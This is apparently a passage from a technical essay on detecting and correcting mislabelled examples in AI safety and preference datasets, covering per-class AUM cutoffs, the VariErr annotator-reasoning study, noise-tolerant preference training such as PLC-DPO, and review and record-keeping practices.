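Correct rare labels are easier to tell from wrong ones when the rare cases share a label. Networks learn small groups later, so labels in those groups will usually have a lower average area under the margin (AUM), and a single cutoff for the whole dataset will remove too many of them. Developers can instead set a separate cutoff for each class, so that each label is compared only with others in its class. Suppose the average AUM is 4 for "safe" and 1 for a rare class, "chemical hazard". A "chemical hazard" label with an AUM of 0.5 looks suspicious compared with the whole dataset but is ordinary for its class.

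A separate cutoff for each class, like the thresholds in confident learning, needs enough examples of that class and doesn't help a rare case inside a large class. Developers may therefore have to divide a class such as "unsafe" by type of harm before they clean it.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

An annotator's reason for a label contains information that the label does not, and other people can check it. For example, an annotator might explain that different pool chemicals can react violently with each other, which a chemist can check in minutes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested judging reasons this way with VariErr, a dataset whose four annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them.

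Annotators for VariErr decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the prices differed, but rejected that reason in the second round, so VariErr counts the label as an error. Two other annotators accepted the reason, and a vote that excluded the original annotator would have kept the label.

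In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators did not uphold about 11% of the explanations they had written. After the researchers removed the errors, items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels, so much of the disagreement came from different reasonable readings rather than from mistakes.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well different methods ranked the 878 labels, 129 of which were errors. Average precision is high when the errors come near the top of the list.

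| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Low confidence during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, shown the reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Few votes from 100 online workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Few votes from the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Other annotators' judgments of the reasons | 46.5% | 47 |

A few trained people who had read the reasons did better than 100 online workers who had only chosen labels. The best result, 50.4%, came from counting the four annotators' votes and using training confidence to break ties. Training history is therefore more useful for supplementing human labels than for replacing them.

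Most false alarms were on contested cases. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be wrong, at most 11 were ordinary correct labels, and the same was true of each human ranking. Deleting GPT-4's top 100 would have removed 46 errors, but also at least 43 valid labels from items with more than one reasonable answer.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's two rounds to separate the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators. This could help a developer distinguish a hard question from a consistently strict annotator. But VariErr covers only one English-language task, and safety judgments may be harder to settle with a one-sentence reason.

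### What researchers have tried on preference pairs

Recent work on alignment data mostly changes how a model learns from suspect pairs and leaves the stored labels alone. A common correction assumes that a known share ε of the labels is reversed at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for developers, gives the corrected loss as

((1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε).

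On average, this cancels the effect of random errors. It treats every pair alike, so it does not single out rare cases. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that preference data contains more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and calls learning from this kind of noise an open problem.

The guide also suggests dropping pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree, or on which a reward model disagrees with the label. For safety labels, the 70% rule would delete the lynching conversation, which 59% of raters called unsafe. The guide also suggests relabeling the most uncertain pairs, which is much safer for contested cases if the developer keeps the annotators' votes.

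*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives pairs different weights during training. Its method beat other noise-tolerant methods on Anthropic's data, both with random errors and with errors that favored shorter responses. The paper warns that its ranking of pairs is not an estimate of data quality, so developers should not use it as a list of labels to delete.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, adapted direct preference optimization to divide each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. The method calculates how strongly the model being trained supports the label, compared with a fixed earlier version of the model. It then expresses this support as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the recent average. The weights are proportional to

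- *π*(right) × exp(*z* / *a*)
- *π*(reversed) × exp(−*z* / *a*)
- *π*(tie) × exp(−|*z*| / *b*)

where the *π* values are starting weights and *a* and *b* control how sharply the weights change. If the starting weights are equal and *a* and *b* are both 1, a pair at *z* = 0 gets a third of its weight on each possibility. At *z* = −2, 96% of the weight goes to "reversed". The method begins with ordinary training and applies only a limited correction when no possibility clearly leads.

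Cho and colleagues compared the method with standard training in 57 combinations of model, dataset and test. Responses from models trained with the method won 60.5% of the comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method. Four other noise-tolerant methods averaged between 46.7% and 50.3%, so they did no better than standard training overall. In a smaller test of the method's parts, the full method won 59.0%, while a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4%. A version without the delayed start and the limit on uncertain corrections won only 48.9%, which suggests that acting early on a model's uncertainty does harm.

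These results are good evidence for average quality but weak evidence for rare cases. When Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, a reversed pair got more "reversed" weight than an unreversed pair only about 73% of the time. In a separate test with 5% of the labels corrupted, "reversed" received 26.5% of the total weight. Some original labels were surely wrong too, but the method probably also gave "reversed" weight to many correct ones. The method also barely detected disagreement among people, with an average "tie" weight of 0.081 on unanimous pairs and 0.090 on divided ones.

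Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the model and its fixed earlier version have the same systematic errors. If both favor refusing every question about overdoses, the toddler pair could get a strongly negative *z*, and training could then teach the model the opposite of the annotator's choice.

### Comparing the treatments

Goswami and colleagues report that most studies remove suspect examples, fewer relabel them or change their influence on training, and only some ask an expert. These choices affect rare cases very differently.

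Suppose an annotator correctly labels the pool chlorine answer "unsafe", but a program gives that label only a one-in-six chance of being right. The classifier currently gives "unsafe" a 50% probability. Standard training pushes the classifier's log-odds in proportion to the example's weight times (the target probability minus the current one), with a positive result moving it toward "unsafe".

| Treatment | Push toward "unsafe" | Effect on the correct rare case | Main cost |
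|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | +0.50 | The model learns the warning | Real errors keep their full effect |
| Give one-sixth weight | +0.08 | The model learns a little | Real errors still do some harm |
| Remove | 0 | The model learns nothing from it | Lost examples |
| Keep as a 1/6 probability | −0.33 | The model is pulled toward 17% | Needs a good estimate of the probability |
| Flip | −0.50 | The model learns the opposite | New false labels |
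| Send to an expert | +0.50 if the expert confirms it | The warning survives | Time and money |

If the label is wrong, each of these pushes has the opposite value, and flipping the label is the best automatic choice. Flipping suits a plain error with only one possible correction, but in PrefCleanBench it usually did worse than removal.

Giving a label less weight and keeping it as a probability can push a model in opposite directions. A label with less weight still trains the model toward the annotator's label, whereas a probability of one-sixth trains it mostly toward the alternative, although it stops the model from becoming certain. A classifier that settles at 17% could still send the pool chlorine answer to a reviewer if the developer reviews everything above 10%. For a contested case, the split in human votes is a better source for the probability than a program's confidence in the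 label, because the votes measure the disagreement directly.

Of the options in the table, only an expert brings new knowledge about the example. Goswami and colleagues describe a method, CINCER, that shows the expert a suspect example along with a training example that conflicts with it. For the pool chlorine answer, the conflicting example might be a harmless tip about combining two half-full containers of the same product. Comparing the two could help the expert see why the program flagged the answer and why the labels should differ.

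### Safeguards for automatic cleaning

Pleiss and colleagues warn that any automated procedure for finding bad labels can create or amplify biases, and suggest checking whether the procedure's mistakes follow a pattern. A developer can do this by reviewing a random sample of removed and flipped examples, which should cover each category and each direction of change. If rare correct labels make up 1% of the removals, a single random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

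A limit on removals in each category can prevent the worst losses. If a developer may remove 5% of a dataset of 10,000 examples, a program could delete all 100 answers about household chemicals and stay within the limit. A 5% limit on that category would allow only five removals. Support for such limits is indirect and comes from the pruning studies in which a few weak classes lost many examples, and from the similar limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend for removing annotators. Exceeding the limit should also prompt a review, because the category may simply contain many real errors.

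A developer could test how a program treats rare cases by adding 50 that experts have verified, together with 50 known errors. If the program flags 40 of the errors and 30 of the rare cases, a flag raises the odds that a label is wrong in the opening example only from 5 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1, which would be a clear reason not to flip flagged labels automatically.

Developers should also keep the original text, every annotator's label and a record of each change. Storing these costs very little and lets developers reverse mistakes, as NASA's stored measurements let its scientists recalculate the ozone values. A separate file of removed examples is enough, as long as the next round of cleaning starts from the originals.

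### The cost of review and the mistakes of experts

The strongest practical objection to careful review is that it takes too much labor. VariErr took about 20 minutes of labor per item. At that rate, reviewing the 600 errors and exceptions in a dataset of 10,000 would take 200 hours, which many developers could manage. If a program flagged 6% of two million comments, the same review would take 40,000 hours.

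Developers don't need the full procedure for every flag. A quick check can settle plain errors, such as the hacking question labeled "unsafe", and leave more time for labels where a mistake would be serious. The cost rule can help prioritize flags. If *E* is 1, *X* is 5 and a flagged label has a five-in-six chance of being wrong, keeping and flipping each have an expected cost of 0.83. Review by an expert who is wrong 10% of the time reduces this to 0.17. Review is most valuable here because neither automatic choice is better.

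Experts can also make the result worse. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, flipping every flagged label in this example would leave an expected 17% of them wrong, while relying on an expert who is wrong 20% of the time would leave 20% wrong. A reviewer who knows no chemistry may be wrong even more often about pool chemicals. Developers should therefore test reviewers on verified examples and choose people who know the subject.

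A second review of a contested case is more useful when it adds a vote and a reason to the record than when it replaces the first label. Replacing the label would often swap one person's opinion for another's without correcting an error.
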